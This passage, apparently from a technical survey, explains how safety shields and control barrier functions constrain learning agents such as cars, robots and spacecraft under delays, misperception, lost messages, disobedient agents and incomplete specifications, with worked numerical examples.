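The shielded car avoided every collision in the intersection tests. With longer delays it braked earlier, and the shield often switched on and off because it prepared for dangerous moves that the other car then didn't make. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes delay-resilient shields that act either before or after the agent chooses an action. Either way, the guarantee covers only delays of up to δ steps.

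### Observations that are wrong

A camera can also misread the gap. A cautious shield considers every state that could have produced the reading, as in the subset construction. But if the camera can occasionally mistake any gap for any other, every reading leaves all gaps possible, so the car can hardly move. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) argue in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that such shields can be too conservative to be usable.

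Conformal prediction turns the camera's single estimate into a set of estimates that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Engineers use labelled images to work out how large the sets must be. The shield by Scarbro and colleagues then allows only actions that are safe for every state in the set. For example, if the set contains gaps of 3 and 4, a car at speed 2 has to slow down, because holding its speed is safe at a gap of 4 but not at 3.

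The 95% is an average over the situations in the labelled images. Scarbro and Mangal point out that it can stop being true when the control policy changes, even if the camera works as before. Suppose the sets contain the true gap in 99% of cases when the gap is wide, but in only 60% when it is narrow. If a cautious driver recorded the images and only a tenth of them show narrow gaps, the average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. For a bolder driver who spends half the time at narrow gaps, the average is 79.5%. Adding a shield can itself cause such a change, because it alters which states the car visits.

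Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate the error rates separately for each state, so the rates don't depend on how often the car is in that state. Each estimate is an interval because the data are limited.

Suppose a gap of 4 produces the reading "4" with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98, and a gap of 3 produces it with a probability between 0.02 and 0.10. If both gaps were equally likely before the reading, the probability that the gap is really 4 lies between

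0.90/(0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90 and 0.98/(0.98 + 0.02) = 0.98.

The shield uses the lower value. If an action must be safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the car at speed 2 has to slow down, but with a threshold of 0.90 it may hold its speed.

Over many steps, the possible probabilities form a complicated set, so the method encloses them in a larger, simpler set. The guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds with high probability over the training data, as long as the true error rates lie within the intervals. If fog pushed the error rates outside those intervals, the guarantee would no longer hold. In tests on four benchmarks, including an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, the method was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models but doesn't provide the guarantee.

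### Lost messages

Raju and colleagues' enforcers assume that every agent in a communication group has the others' plans. If the green robot's message were lost in the earlier example, the blue robot's enforcer would detect no conflict and the robots would collide.

A protocol can limit the damage from lost messages if every agent can stay safe without receiving one. With factored shields, for example, a robot can treat a missing reply as a refusal, so a lost approval only makes it wait at the border.

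A similar rule could protect vehicles that commit to plans, as they do in the method of Vielmetti and colleagues. The proof for that method assumes that messages arrive instantly. Under the rule, a vehicle would announce a new plan but follow the old one until its neighbours had confirmed that the new plan was safe. Once a neighbour confirmed, it would avoid both plans until it learned which one the vehicle was following. If the confirmation were lost, the vehicle would continue with its old plan, which the neighbour would still be avoiding. The drawback is that neighbours would sometimes keep clear of a path that no vehicle was using.

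### Agents that do not obey

A post-posed shield's guarantee holds even if the learned policy tries to cause a crash. The danger comes from agents that have no shield or can bypass theirs.

In the earlier contract between two cars, the rear car followed at speed 3 with a gap of 1, relying on the front car to brake gently. If the front car stops instantly instead, the rear car can slow only to speed 2 and crashes.

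An engineer who does not trust an agent can treat it as part of the environment and assume it may take any physically possible action. Yin and colleagues describe such models for robots that work among freely moving passengers, and Könighofer and colleagues used one for the drone whose opponent tries to ram it. A shield built on such a model assumes nothing about which of these actions the other agent will choose, but it may have to be very restrictive, or may not exist, as with car 2 in Brorholt and colleagues' example.

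The guarantee also depends on how many agents may disobey. Suppose ten robots wait at a doorway with room for one, and every robot's mask allows only "wait". If one robot disobeys and enters, it does no harm because it is alone in the doorway, but if two enter, they can collide. To tolerate even one disobedient robot, the shields must keep all the obedient ones out of the doorway permanently.

### Specifications that leave out the harm

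A shield enforces only its specification. In the pedestrian tests by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a state is unsafe if the car drives faster than 2 m/s, is less than 5 metres from the pedestrian and is further from the crosswalk than the pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian at 2 m/s therefore satisfies the specification.

A specification can also leave out what the system is meant to do. If the only requirement is that robots never collide, a shield can satisfy it by stopping them all. Rotating priorities, as in the enforcers, can prevent permanent blocking, but only on suitable maps.

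According to Könighofer and colleagues, a shield that keeps the goal reachable can be enough for a liveness property if the agent occasionally acts at random, because the agent then eventually reaches the goal by chance. This may take an extremely long time. If an agent with five actions acts at random 10% of the time, and its policy otherwise never picks the right action, it makes the right move with probability 0.02 and ten right moves in a row with probability of about 10⁻¹⁷.

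### Shields that enforce progress

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, build shields that enforce liveness directly. They first solve a parity game and summarise its winning strategies in a template with three kinds of rules:

- The agent must never take certain actions.
- It must eventually stop taking certain other actions.
- If it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep taking at least one action from a given group there.

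The shield enforces the last rule by counting how often the agent has passed up the required actions and making them more likely each time. Suppose a patrol robot must pass through a doorway again and again, but under its learned policy it waits with probability 0.9 and enters with probability 0.1. The shield adds γ times the count to the value for entering, then rescales both values so that they sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, the probability of entering rises to 1.1/2 = 0.55 after the robot has waited ten times. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a threshold θ. With θ = 0.05, it removes waiting after 170 waits, so the robot has to enter. The count then returns to zero.

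Anand and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies the whole specification if it starts in the winning region and the game graph is correct. With a larger γ, the shield enforces the goal more often but interferes more with the learned policy. In tests on 383 random grids, robots with a larger γ visited the required region more often but earned lower rewards.

They also computed shields for two cooks in Overcooked who must repeatedly produce soups that meet extra requirements. The largest game had 2.2 million states, and the computation took about an hour. The game models both cooks together, as it would for a central shield.

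In another test, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a randomly placed pad. The shields used a 60×60 grid that greatly simplified the craft's motion, so neither shield had a guarantee. The table shows the results for 200 starts.

| Shield | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8082 |
| Safety and liveness | 87% | 4650 |

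### Changing requirements and unlimited numbers

Engineers may also change a specification while the agents are running. Anand and colleagues' method can compute a template for the new requirement and combine it with the existing template, without retraining the policy. The guarantee still holds if, when the change is made, the agent is in the winning region for all the requirements combined. If an action becomes permanently unavailable, for example because a motor breaks, the method marks it as forbidden and adjusts the template where rules conflict.

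Another extension allows inputs and outputs to take infinitely many values. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes how to synthesise shields for specifications that compare numbers. In the paper's example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the controller answers with an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, y must not exceed x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10. At the second step, y must be above 9 but at most 10, so if the controller chooses 11, the shield replaces it with 10.

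Although x and y can take infinitely many values, the rules contain only three comparisons: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The method replaces each comparison with a Boolean variable and adds a formula that excludes impossible combinations. For example, if x is at least 10, then y > 9 and y ≤ x cannot both be false. Ordinary LTL synthesis can solve the resulting problem, and a solver converts the Boolean answer back into a number. The method works only for arithmetic in which an algorithm can decide the formulas.

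Rodríguez and colleagues can build the shield from a single controller or from the winning region. Building it from the winning region leads to less interference, because a shield built from one controller may override a harmless output that differs from that controller's output.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers can also enforce safety in continuous systems with control barrier functions, without building a finite game. Such a function h assigns a number to every state, and the system is safe as long as h ≥ 0. The controller may use any input that satisfies

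dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. The closer h gets to 0, the more slowly it may fall. At 0 it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance left over after full braking, g − v²/(2b), where g is now the gap in metres, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking. If g = 30 m, v = 10 m/s and b = 2 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, so h = 5 m. With an acceleration of a, h changes at −v(1 + a/b) = −10(1 + a/2) metres per second. If α is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 5 metres per second, so a can be at most −1 m/s². The car must start braking gently, whereas a shield that allowed every safe action would not intervene yet.

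As with a shield from a safety game, this guarantee holds forever if the model is correct and there is always an input that satisfies the inequality. In this example, full braking always satisfies it. But someone has to find a suitable function, which is difficult when the team has many agents.

Learned graph control barrier functions use a neural network for this purpose. The network represents nearby agents as a graph, and each agent needs only what it can sense around itself, so the same network can run on larger teams than it was trained with. However, training tests the inequality only at sampled states. Unless a separate proof covers the remaining states, the evidence for safety is simulation without collisions, as it is for the learned shields of Melcer and colleagues. Solving a safety game, by contrast, checks every state of the finite model.
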